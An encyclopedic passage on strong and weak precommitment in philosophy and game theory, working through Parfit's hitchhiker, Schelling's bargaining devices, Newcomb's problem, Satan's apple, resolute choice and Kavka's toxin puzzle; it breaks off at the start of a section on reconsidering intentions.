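# Strong and weak precommitment: when agents keep their commitments and when others can rely on them

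## What precommitment is, and what makes it strong or weak

A precommitment is a step that an agent takes now to settle what it will do later, when it may prefer to do something else. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship came within earshot of the Sirens. A saver puts money into an account that charges a fee for early withdrawal. Some writers also count a firm enough decision, while others deny that a decision alone changes anything. The idea entered economics in the mid-1950s through Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and Robert Strotz's on self-control. Philosophers have since argued over whether a rational agent needs precommitment and, if so, which kind.

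In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes a dilemma that suggests agents don't need commitment. Committing to an option looks redundant if the agent already prefers it, and irrational if the agent prefers something else. Andreou answers that in some situations, an agent can get the benefits of cooperation or self-control only if it is able to commit to an option it likes less. A story about a car ride has become a standard example of such a situation.

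### Parfit's hitchhiker

A man is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. Both care only about their own interests, so she will take him to town only if she gains from it. He has no cash but could withdraw $1,000 from an ATM once they arrive. She does not want to have to sue him afterwards, so she asks whether he will pay, and she reads faces so well that he cannot fool her. She will take him if she sees that he will pay, and otherwise she will leave him to die.

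Once he is in town, though, the driver cannot undo the rescue, and paying would only make him $1,000 poorer. He can work this out in the desert, so he knows that he would refuse to pay. His face shows it, and the driver goes on without him.

The story has lower stakes in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The narrator's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver there "a great reward" for a lift home. He spends the night stranded because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. The dying man, the $1,000 and the expert in facial expressions appear in Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) also treats death as equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and makes the driver 99 per cent accurate in detecting lies. The calculations below use these figures but assume that the driver never errs,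 because how accurate she must be is a question about verification.

Parfit argued that the man could not simply decide, there in the desert, to pay. The man knows that he never does what will be worse for him, and that paying will be worse for him after the ride. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he sometimes acts against his own interest. The argument is sound for the man in the story, but it depends on the stipulation that he always chooses what is better for him from that moment on. Much of the later dispute is about whether a rational agent has to be like that.

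### Why the promise fails

The man's promise is not credible, meaning that the driver does not believe he will keep it. Better acting would not help him, because the driver is right that he won't keep it.

His situation is also one of dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring one plan beforehand and a different act when the time comes. In the desert he prefers riding and paying to staying where he is, by a margin of $999,000, but in town he prefers to keep the $1,000. A more familiar cause of dynamic inconsistency is impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who means to save for retirement but who, whenever the chance to save comes close, would rather spend the money on one more small indulgence. That person's ranking of the two rewards flips as the smaller one gets close. The hitchhiker, by contrast, weighs his life against his money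 in the same way throughout. His preference changes because once he is in town he has already been rescued, and nothing he does can affect that.

In reasoning this way he follows causal decision theory, on which an agent should judge an act by what the act itself brings about. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

where the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, U is the value the agent puts on each outcome, and P(Sᵢ if A) is the probability of a state given whatever causal influence the act has on it. Evidence is not enough. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent should prefer an efficacious act to an auspicious one, that is, an act that produces good outcomes to an act that is merely a sign of them. For the man in town, having been rescued is certain whichever act he chooses. Paying comes out at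 −$1,000 and refusing at zero, so he refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential decision theorist, who treats an act as good when it would be good news, refuses too. He can already see that he is in town, and paying would bring him no further good news about that.

Game theorists reach the same conclusion using Reinhard Selten's notion of subgame perfection. Roughly, a plan counts only if the player would choose each of its steps on reaching it. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, and a set of strategies is subgame perfect if no player could gain by changing only their own strategy in any subgame, including those that play never reaches. In a short game, one can find such strategies by working backwards. Suppose the trip costs the driver $50. At the last move, the man can pay $1,000 or pay nothing, so he refuses to pay. One move earlier, the driver would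 therefore lose $50 by taking him and nothing by leaving him, so she leaves him. She can predict his refusal without reading his face, as long as she knows what sort of agent he is. He loses his life and she misses out on a $950 profit, although both would have preferred the ride with the payment.

The saver's problem and the hitchhiker's have the same form for a single decision-maker. *Commitment and weakness of will in game theory and neoclassical economics* (2009) compares a financial decision that is inconsistent over time with a game that has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and concludes that the two are isomorphic for one decision-maker. Its broader claim is that economists and game theorists are wrong to assume that people never commit themselves.

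### Strong and weak commitments

The man in the desert could make his promise reliable by handing over something that he gets back only when he pays. He could also set up a bank transfer that goes through when he arrives, whether he likes it or not. Or he could decide to pay and be the kind of person who then pays.

"Strong" and "weak" have no settled meaning here, so the definitions that follow are stipulated. A strong commitment removes the other options, or makes deviating so unattractive that the agent keeps the commitment even when choosing afresh based on future consequences. A weak commitment leaves the other options open and attractive, so keeping it depends on the agent's resolve or way of deciding. The transfer is a strong commitment, as is the deposit if it is valuable enough, while making up one's mind is a weak one.

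How valuable is enough? Call whatever the agent loses by breaking the commitment its bond, b, and call what the agent gains by breaking it g. The commitment is strong when

b ≥ g

with both measured by what they are worth to the agent. For the hitchhiker g is $1,000. Suppose he gives the driver his watch, which is worth $600 to him. In town he can pay and be $1,000 down, or refuse and be $600 down. He refuses, and the driver, who can do the same subtraction, never takes him. If the watch is worth $1,500 to him, refusing leaves him $500 worse off than paying, so he pays, and "ride, then pay" becomes a plan that survives working backwards. At exactly $1,000 he is indifferent, and the rule assumes that he then keeps his word; a careful driver would want a dollar more. Chris_Leong, in *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives the usual game-theoretic test in the stricter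 form, on which the penalty has to outweigh the benefit.

A sufficient bond costs the man nothing if he keeps his promise, since he gets the watch back. He ends up $1,000 poorer but alive. The watch does not have to be worth much to the driver, and it may be better if it is not. If she could sell it for $1,500, she might prefer keeping it to accepting the $1,000, and the man would then need a commitment from her to return it.

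The rule also assumes that the man is certain to lose the bond if he breaches. If he would lose it only half the time, it would take a $2,000 bond to hold him to a $1,000 payment. The value of g can also change. If he reached town and discovered that the same $1,000 would buy him medicine worth $5,000 to him, the $1,500 watch would no longer hold him, because a bond makes a breach more expensive but still leaves him the decision. The bank transfer would still hold him, because it is a case of binding, which irrevocably fixes the future act.

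Conscience can serve as a bond, just as money can. Someone who would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the guilt of cheating the person who saved his life has a strong commitment under the rule, even if he has no money to post as a bond. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the reader would of course pay, out of honesty. The example therefore stipulates that the man is perfectly selfish, which removes the bond of conscience and leaves only the question of whether he could still keep his word.

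A commitment is weak in the present sense if a person who chose afresh by consequences, in the same situation with the same incentives, would break it. A weak commitment can still be reliable. Parfit contrasts the narrator with a trustworthy person who keeps promises even when doing so will be worse for him, and the driver would have taken that person home. If his trustworthiness is a plain disposition, with no pangs of conscience to act as a penalty, his commitment is weak but entirely credible to someone who can tell that he has this disposition.

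Several other distinctions resemble the one between strong and weak precommitment. The closest is between binding and resolve, where resolve means keeping to an earlier decision without binding, even though a fresh choice would go the other way. Andreou makes much the same distinction between precommitment devices, which make defection impossible or extremely costly, and a resolute agent's willingness to stick to a plan that conflicts with its present preferences. Economists who study saving and smoking distinguish hard devices, which carry a real economic penalty, from soft ones, whose penalty is psychological or social. This distinction is about the kind of penalty, not its size, so it does not match strong and weak. A $5 fine is a hard device but will not stop many smokers, while a vow made before one's whole family is a soft device, and the shame of breaking it may well exceed g. Chris_Leong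 also distinguishes formal from effective precommitment, based on how an outsider could foresee the act.

### Three separate questions

The bond rule addresses whether an agent will follow through on a commitment. Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one: whether the agent can tell that the trigger condition (the event on which it is supposed to act) has occurred, and whether others can tell that the commitment exists and, later, that the agent kept it.

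Chris_Leong, writing about agents who face a predictor, separates two conditions. A precommitment earns the predictor's reward if the predictor can read it, and it binds the agent if the agent actually follows through. Suppose the man's sister has his watch and will smash it if he ever cheats a rescuer. He would then follow through, but a driver who cannot read faces and has never heard of the sister will leave him where he is, despite his strong commitment. A gifted liar with no commitment at all would get a ride from the same driver.

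The hitchhiker can easily tell when his trigger condition is met, since he can hardly be mistaken about having arrived in town. Other agents may find this harder. Suppose two shops agree to keep prices up, and each vows to undercut the other if the other cheats. If one shop's sales fall, the cause may be a secret discount at the other shop or a slow month. A large bond ensures that the shop will punish whatever it takes for cheating, but doesn't help it recognise cheating. The bond could even make matters worse by forcing the shop to start a price war against a partner who had kept the agreement.

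### Promises and threats

The hitchhiker's commitment is a promise, which is a commitment to reward someone for doing something. A threat is a commitment to harm someone for doing something. Others can doubt either one, because keeping it may be against the agent's interest when the time comes. Suppose a store tells a rival that it will start a price war if the rival opens in its town. The store earns 10 while it is alone, 4 if it shares the market peacefully and 1 in a price war. The rival earns nothing by staying away, 4 by sharing and −2 in a war. If the rival believes the threat, it stays away, and neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. This one is not subgame perfect, because once the rival has opened, the store does better by sharing than by fighting, and a rival that sees this will open.

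The bond rule applies to the store's threat too. The store gains 4 − 1 = 3 by breaking the threat, so posting a bond of 3 or more that it loses if it doesn't fight makes the threat strong. The rival then expects −2 from opening and stays away. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has to pay when his promise works, the store has to fight only when its threat fails.

### Newcomb's problem and the three views

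Much of the argument over weak commitments uses another example, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice cannot change what the opaque box contains and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Yet people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a causal decision theorist would eagerly bind herself to taking one box before the prediction, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the opaque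 box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can even hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box although taking one box is irrational. If both boxes are transparent, the problem becomes the hitchhiker's, with the full box corresponding to the ride and the $1,000 left behind corresponding to the payment.

Views differ on what an agent should do if it reaches town without having bound itself. Some hold that a rational agent chooses afresh at every point, so an earlier commitment governs its act only if that commitment removed the alternatives or made them too unattractive. Others hold that a resolution can be enough, because a rational agent can keep to what it decided with nothing to hold it there. Such an agent, Andreou suggests, would need precommitment devices only to make up for a lapse in rationality. Still others, including Yudkowsky and Soares,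 hold that a good policy needs no separate act of commitment, because the agent should act as it would have precommitted to act.

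## The view that only binding counts

Suppose the driver misreads the hitchhiker's face and takes him to town after all. The hitchhiker hasn't handed over his watch or set up a transfer, but he sincerely meant to pay when he was in the desert. Does that earlier intention give him any reason to pay now?

On the view that only binding counts, his past intention to pay does not by itself give him a reason to pay. He chooses by the consequences of paying, and his past intention is not one of them. Unless guilt at going back on it serves as a bond, he would be giving up $1,000 because of a fact about his past. He can also cancel the intention as easily as he formed it, even when the money is due, whereas under a contract only the driver could release him. And if deciding on an act were enough to create a reason for it, people could make any foolish act reasonable by deciding on it the day before.

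So the view recognises strong commitments, including those that rest on a large enough bond, and gives weak ones no weight.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) reject judging a sequence of choices as a whole. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, and that a norm that applied only to whole sequences would not move anyone making one of those decisions. On this view, an agent meets the requirements of decision theory if each choice is rational when the agent makes it. One could object that the man should judge his conduct as a whole, and that "ride, then pay" is better than "stay and die". Most of the disagreement with the other views is about whether choices should be judged one at a time.

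### Gaining by giving up options

An agent that wants to settle how it will act later must therefore change the situation it will face. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how much a bargainer can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His central claim was that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

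His main example is the sale of a house. The seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer can announce that he is resolved not to go higher, but the seller may doubt it, and the buyer may not know what he'd do if the announcement failed. Schelling advises the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay at most $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. If the seller then asks for $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so he would walk away. The seller can see this and takes the $16,000.

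Here the most the buyer could gain by breaking his commitment is just under $4,000, so the $5,000 bond is large enough. A $2,000 bond would have been worse than none. The seller could hold out for $17,900, and the buyer would pay that plus the $2,000 forfeit, which would leave him only $100 better off than with no house. Without the bond, the same price would leave him $2,100 better off. Schelling (1980) argues more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a penalty too small to change what a player will do is just a loss he imposes on himself.

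The bet has another weakness. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. If the buyer had bet with many people, it would be harder to buy them all off.

Schelling describes several other devices. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke knows the army will have to fight. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, so a robber has no reason to threaten him. In these cases the agent has removed the option the other side was counting on.

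A party can make a commitment more credible by handing the decision to a delegate. A board of directors can authorize an agent to spend at most $16,000 on a house, and then be unable to meet again for months. The agent cannot offer more even if he wants to. Or the delegate may have different incentives from the person he acts for. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car would probably settle. His insurance company is more likely to go to court, because it needs people to believe its threats after future accidents.

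An agent can commit itself by putting its reputation at stake, and how much it stakes depends on its future dealings. A union that bargains with many plants loses credibility at all of them if it backs down at one, while a management with a single plant and a single union has much less to lose. This kind of commitment works only if an audience can see both the original position and the final outcome. The audience is sometimes the other party, as when two firms expect to negotiate again next year.

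This way of thinking changed game theory. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the cooperative models that dominated the field in the 1950s had assumed there were no problems of commitment. John Harsanyi and Selten, who did much to replace those models, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether agents can make firm commitments. Selten's subgame perfection formalizes the view that only binding counts.

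### Satan's apple

In bargaining, a commitment works by changing what another person does. Ulysses needed one because he expected the Sirens to distort his desires, and Strotz studied people whose preferences shift with time. Arntzenius and colleagues describe someone who needs to bind herself even though her desires never change and she doesn't need anyone to believe her.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers. The first slice is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Satan makes the offers faster and faster,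 so that he has made them all within two minutes. Her total comes to

- 0 if she takes nothing,
- 1 − (1/2)ⁿ if she takes the first n slices and stops,
- 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes them all.

Eve will take either finitely many of the other slices and stay in the Garden, or infinitely many and have to leave. Taking the first slice doesn't change which of these happens, and it gives her an extra 1/2 in both cases, so she is better off taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later slice, with an extra 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. She therefore takes them all and ends up at −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every slice or 1,023/1,024 by stopping after ten.

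If Eve had to choose her whole selection at once, she could reject Satan's argument. If there were finitely many selections, one would be best, and it would include any slice that was always worth adding. But there are infinitely many slices, so she can improve any finite selection by adding another, and no selection is best. She should pick some large finite number of slices and not worry that a larger number would have been slightly better.

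When the offers come one at a time, it matters whether she can bind herself. If she can, she commits to taking only the first ten slices, and is in much the same position as if she were choosing everything at once. If she can't, she might still announce that she will stop after a million. But when the next slice arrives, taking it is better than refusing it for the same reason as before, so she takes it and gains nothing from the announcement.

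The argument depends on Eve being sure that her present choice will not affect her later ones. If she thought that taking the first slice would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she ought to refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the assumption by replacing her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so he recommends taking slice 37. Every other adviser recommends taking the slice assigned to him for the same reason. An evidential decision theorist might refuse because refusing is evidence that similar advisers refuse too, but the three philosophers are causal decision theorists and do not accept this reasoning.

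Binding would also have to be extremely reliable. They credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that if Eve had even a one in ten million chance of slipping at each later slice, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. A bond could also help her. If she were fined an amount worth 0.001 to her for every slice she took after the tenth, she would do better to refuse each one, since even the eleventh is worth less than 0.0005.

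Arntzenius and colleagues do think an ordinary intention can sometimes help. In one example, Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and may say "0" every time. If forming an intention to say "1" would make him more likely to do so, he is irrational not to form it. The intention helps him by causing later acts that he has no reason to avoid, whereas Eve gains something every time she drops her intention.

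They conclude that Eve makes no mistake and that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later discussion of the case, gives a reason to be uneasy about this conclusion. Agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together lead to a sure loss. Philosophers usually take this vulnerability as a sign of defective preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

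The case depends on there being infinitely many slices. If there were a hundred slices and God expelled Eve for taking more than fifty, she would refuse the fifty-first and stay. The infinite case is useful because it isolates the inability to bind oneself from everything else that might explain a bad result. Finite examples have to be cases like the hitchhiker's, where the trouble involves someone else's prediction.

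### When binding is unavailable

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the devices he lists are unreliable or only occasionally available. A theory that leads people to disaster whenever they lack such a device seems a poor guide.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the agent's circumstances. Meacham generalises this reply into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory of decision making has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory. He compares binding with randomising to argue that the principle is false.

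Meacham's comparison uses a case called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts very well, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to be. Under causal decision theory the man can't settle on either city, because as soon as he expects to go to one, the other looks safer. Some defenders of the theory have answered that he should toss a coin, which gives him an even chance of survival if Death can't predict it. Meacham objects that a man with an unpredictable coin faces a different problem, so his success doesn't defend the theory's advice to a man without one. An omniscient agent would also avoid the theory's bad results, he points out, but nobody thinks that excuses them. In the same way, Eve would be in a different situation if she could bind herself, so the fact that she would do well there doesn't defend the theory's advice to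 her when she can't.

He accepts a weaker excuse, that Eve's fate would not count against any particular theory if no theory could save her without binding. But some theories do save her, including one of his own, on which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do.

Eve's disaster therefore can't be excused as unavoidable for every agent in her position. But someone who thinks agents should judge each choice separately can still hold that view, because a theory that saves Eve must at some point permit her to refuse a slice that she would do better to take, with everything else held fixed. They will call that bad advice at that moment, however well it turns out overall.

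Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, and he is "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that they also need a capacity to bind themselves. He attributes the idea about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they say only that rational people should welcome the capacity, and that lacking it is not a deficiency in rationality.

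### Whether a bound agent still decides

Another puzzle is that if a causal decision theorist binds herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, her own theory seems to have led her to act irrationally.

Schwarz answers that the agent never decides to take one box. By binding herself, she turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deliberating. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box even though, in his view, no agent can rationally decide to do so.

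This fits the hitchhiker's bank transfer but not the watch, because a man who pays to get his watch back is still making a decision.

The distinction is harder to apply to commitments made only in the mind. Arntzenius and colleagues count it as binding if someone can form a plan and make himself into a person who will follow it unreflectively. To an observer, he may look just like someone who has only resolved to follow the plan. The two differ in whether they can reconsider it. If someone can, and would then see nothing to lose by changing his mind, on this view he has no reason to carry on.

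### What binding costs

The house buyer's bet could go wrong in at least two ways. If the seller needs at least $17,000, the buyer loses a sale that might have been worth up to $3,000 to him. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing.

Both sides may also commit at once. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter and whose word becomes absolutely binding when they sign. If the buyer's letter offering $16,000 crosses with a letter in which the seller insists on $19,000, neither can change his offer and there is no sale. Suppose that two uncommitted parties would settle at $18,000. If the seller has not committed, the buyer gains $4,000 by committing and $2,000 by staying flexible. If the seller has committed, the buyer gains nothing by committing and $1,000 by staying flexible. Committing therefore has the higher expected gain only if the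 chance that the seller has already signed is below two in three.

Defenders of the view can accept that binding has these drawbacks. An agent can weigh them when deciding whether to bind herself on a given occasion, but they do not show that an unbound intention would have got the buyer the house for $16,000. They do partly explain the appeal of resolve, since a person who could simply keep to a plan would need no third party and no forfeit.

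### When binding comes too late

The hitchhiker may have left his watch at home, and someone may learn about Newcomb's problem only after the predictor has filled the boxes. In a version that Meacham mentions, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. One answer is to bind oneself early for situations that may never arise. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends this for Newcomb's problem.

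Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them tries to predict what the agent would do in the original problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and otherwise leaves it empty. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, so people who have bound themselves to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take both there get $1,001,000. He argues that nobody can say which disposition is worth having without knowing which demon is more likely.

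A reader of his post replied that the two cases are not equally likely in ordinary life, where people often trust someone because of his character and hardly ever punish him for being trustworthy. This seems right for the hitchhiker, since drivers who leave people they expect to cheat by the roadside must be more common than drivers who leave honest people there. Someone who can make himself trustworthy therefore has a reason to do so before he sets out. Someone who thinks only binding counts can agree with this advice, but it doesn't help a man who is already in the desert and hasn't followed it.

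### Commitments that nobody can enforce

If only binding counts, a promise has no force unless a court will enforce it, a bond backs it or an audience will remember it. Schelling observes that a company's right to be sued is a power, because without it nobody would lend to the company or sign a contract with it. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his captive, and the captive would gladly promise not to identify him, but the captive will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggests that the captive could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, giving the kidnapper something to use against him if he talks.

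When people cannot get a promise enforced, they can sometimes redesign the deal. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. Partners in crime can tear the treasure map in half, so that neither can go after the treasure alone. Schelling also recommends dividing a deal into steps. If two donors each agree to give $1,000,000 to the Red Cross provided the other does, they can pay in a thousand instalments, so that neither ever risks more than $1,000 on the other's good faith.

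On a strict version of this view, though, paying in instalments isn't enough by itself. A donor who decides afresh at each payment has nothing to lose by withholding the last one, so he keeps his money. The other donor can foresee this, so he has no reason to pay the instalment before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier instalment. Instalments limit how much a cheat can take, but they give such donors a reason to pay only if they don't know which payment will be the last, or if they value something that continues after it, such as their reputation.

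Being unable to make an enforceable promise can also protect people. A voter who might like to sell his vote cannot do so under a compulsory secret ballot, because he cannot prove how he voted. For the same reason, nobody can usefully threaten him over his vote.

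## The view that a resolution can be enough

Some philosophers think it can be rational to keep a promise even when no court, bond or audience enforces it. On this view, a hitchhiker who decided in the desert to pay the driver can rationally do so in town. Edward McClennen defended this position, which he called resolute choice, and contrasted it with two other ways of handling a plan that an agent expects to want to abandon.

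### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, turns Ulysses into an office worker whose way home passes a bar called the Sirens. In the office, Ulysses wants to go straight home to dinner. He knows that when his friends call to him from the bar, he will prefer to join them. A detour would get him home without passing it. Verbeek gives no figures, but these would fit the story:

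| Outcome | Value to Ulysses in the office | Value to Ulysses at the bar door |
|---|---|---|
| Home by the short route | 10 | 6 |
| Home by the detour | 8 | 4 |
| Evening in the bar | 3 | 9 |

Ulysses first picks a route. If he picks the short one, he chooses again at the door whether to walk on or go in.

- A naive chooser ignores how his preferences will change. He takes the short route because that plan looks best from the office, goes into the bar when he reaches it, and gets the evening he had valued at 3.
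- A sophisticated chooser plans around his later preferences. He sees that the short route leads to the bar, compares 3 with 8, and takes the detour.
- A resolute chooser decides to take the short route and walk past the bar, and then does so. He gets 10.

People who think only binding counts recommend sophisticated choice, and the detour is a small act of binding. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, complains that the standard theory makes people "settle for a second best outcome", which here is 8 instead of 10.

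Once Ulysses is at the door, he prefers going in (9) to walking on (6), which raises the question of why he would walk on. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* gives McClennen's answer that the later self has an incentive to respect the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice produces the best result for the person over time. For example, even by the standards he has at the door, Ulysses does better by walking past the bar (6) than he would have done by taking the detour (4). A critic can reply that the detour is no longer available when he is at the door. The comparison shows that being a resolute person is good, but we would need a further argument to show that walking on is rational at that moment.

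Verbeek attributes a more basic objection to the social theorist Jon Elster, who holds that people prefer whatever they choose. If so, nobody can choose against a preference, so Ulysses has to use a device such as the detour. Verbeek follows the economist Amartya Sen in rejecting this idea of preference. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, a person can prefer one option and still choose the other.

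People seem able to choose resolutely. In an experiment by the economist John Hey, subjects made two successive decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a random event in between. Most behaved resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive. The experiment doesn't show whether the resolute subjects were rational to choose as they did.

If resolutions were enough, devices that penalise or remove the alternatives might often be wasteful. Andreou argues that using them would then be "a needlessly roundabout route" to benefits that a resolute agent could get without them. Ulysses, for example, ends up worse off by 2 for using a device. She also points out that suitable devices can be hard to find, and that a procrastinator may put off arranging one just as he puts off the work itself. Her conclusion depends on the disputed claim that a rational agent can be resolute.

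### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar view about cooperation. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* explains that Gauthier thinks it is rational, under certain conditions, to be disposed to keep to a fair cooperative scheme even when another act would serve one better. He calls people with this disposition constrained maximisers. They cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return, while a straightforward maximiser takes the option that is best for them at every choice.

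In Andreou's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two bank robbers will serve two years each if both stay silent and eleven each if both give evidence. Giving evidence shortens a robber's own sentence by a year, whatever the other does. Two straightforward maximisers will therefore both give evidence and serve eleven years each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will stay silent and serve two.

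The advantage depends on recognition. Suppose a robber's partner is a constrained maximiser who detects an intending informer with probability d, and stays silent if he detects nothing. The informer can expect to serve

11d + 1 × (1 − d) = 1 + 10d

years. This is more than two if d is above one in ten, so a modest chance of detection is enough to make the disposition worth having, provided the partner reliably recognises people who do have it.

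The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays on Gauthier, reports Parfit's objection that acting on a disposition is not always rational, even if forming it was. In one of Parfit's older examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational and staggers about, inviting the robber to kill the children. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. Moe was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is not rational.

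Gauthier and McClennen reply to this kind of objection by claiming that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating best serves his concerns, and that always choosing the best available act is not the best way of deliberating. Moe is not deliberating at all, so his case counts less against this claim about deliberation than against a claim about dispositions in general.

Gauthier's later work also limits which commitments an agent should keep. In a passage from *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Gauthier says it is rational to act on a commitment provided that the agent expects his life to go better than if he had never made it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because without his commitment he would have died in the desert. He should pay even if he learns in town that the $1,000 would buy him medicine worth $5,000.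 If he had instead put up a $1,500 watch as a bond, he would do better to forfeit the watch and buy the medicine.

The store that threatened a price war fails Gauthier's test. If the rival opens anyway, fighting leaves the store worse off than if it had made no threat and shared the market. The test therefore supports keeping a promise that has worked, but not carrying out a threat that has failed.

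### The toxin puzzle

The hitchhiker owes his life to the driver, which makes it hard to judge his case as a question about rationality alone. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where nobody else has a stake in whether the agent follows through. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she can keep it without drinking the toxin.

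She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so she first thinks of forming the intention and changing her mind in the morning. But someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. She then considers actually drinking the toxin. But she knows at midnight that by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that.

Her son suggests that she sign a contract giving everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Either would be a strong commitment and would win her the money. But the billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so she can rely only on her own resolve.

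Kavka thinks the woman cannot form the intention to drink the toxin, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In his view, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The reward gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. He compares intending to believing, since nobody can believe something just because they are offered a reward for it.

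Gauthier and McClennen hold that she can win. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so she was right to plan to drink the poison, and on their view rationality requires her to carry out the plan. The plan also passes Gauthier's test, because even while she is ill she will be far better off than if she had never made it. Many philosophers count this against the theory, because they find it absurd to drink poison for no further benefit. But if they are right, a clear-headed person will miss out on a million dollars that she could have had for a day's discomfort.

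Resolve has wider support when the problem is temptation. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up. The highest settings are so painful that he would give up all the money to return to 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that he should stop somewhere, but they disagree about whether anyone should drink the toxin.

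The philosopher Michael Bratman explains why the man should stick to a plan of stopping at, say, setting 50. A rational planner considers how he will see things at the end, and a man who drops his plan whenever he prefers to move up will end in a position he regrets. This reasoning does not apply to the woman with the toxin, who will have nothing to regret if she keeps the million and pours the toxin away. A perfectly selfish hitchhiker who gets a ride and keeps his $1,000 will have no regrets either. The prospect of regret therefore gives an agent a reason to resist temptation, but no reason to keep a commitment when the reward depends on someone else reading the agent's mind.

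### Whether to reconsider at all

Suppose the woman goes to bed intending to drink, and wakes up rich. Should she reconsider? In *Strength of Will*, an MIT course handout, Holton (2009) distinguishes two principles that are easy to confuse.

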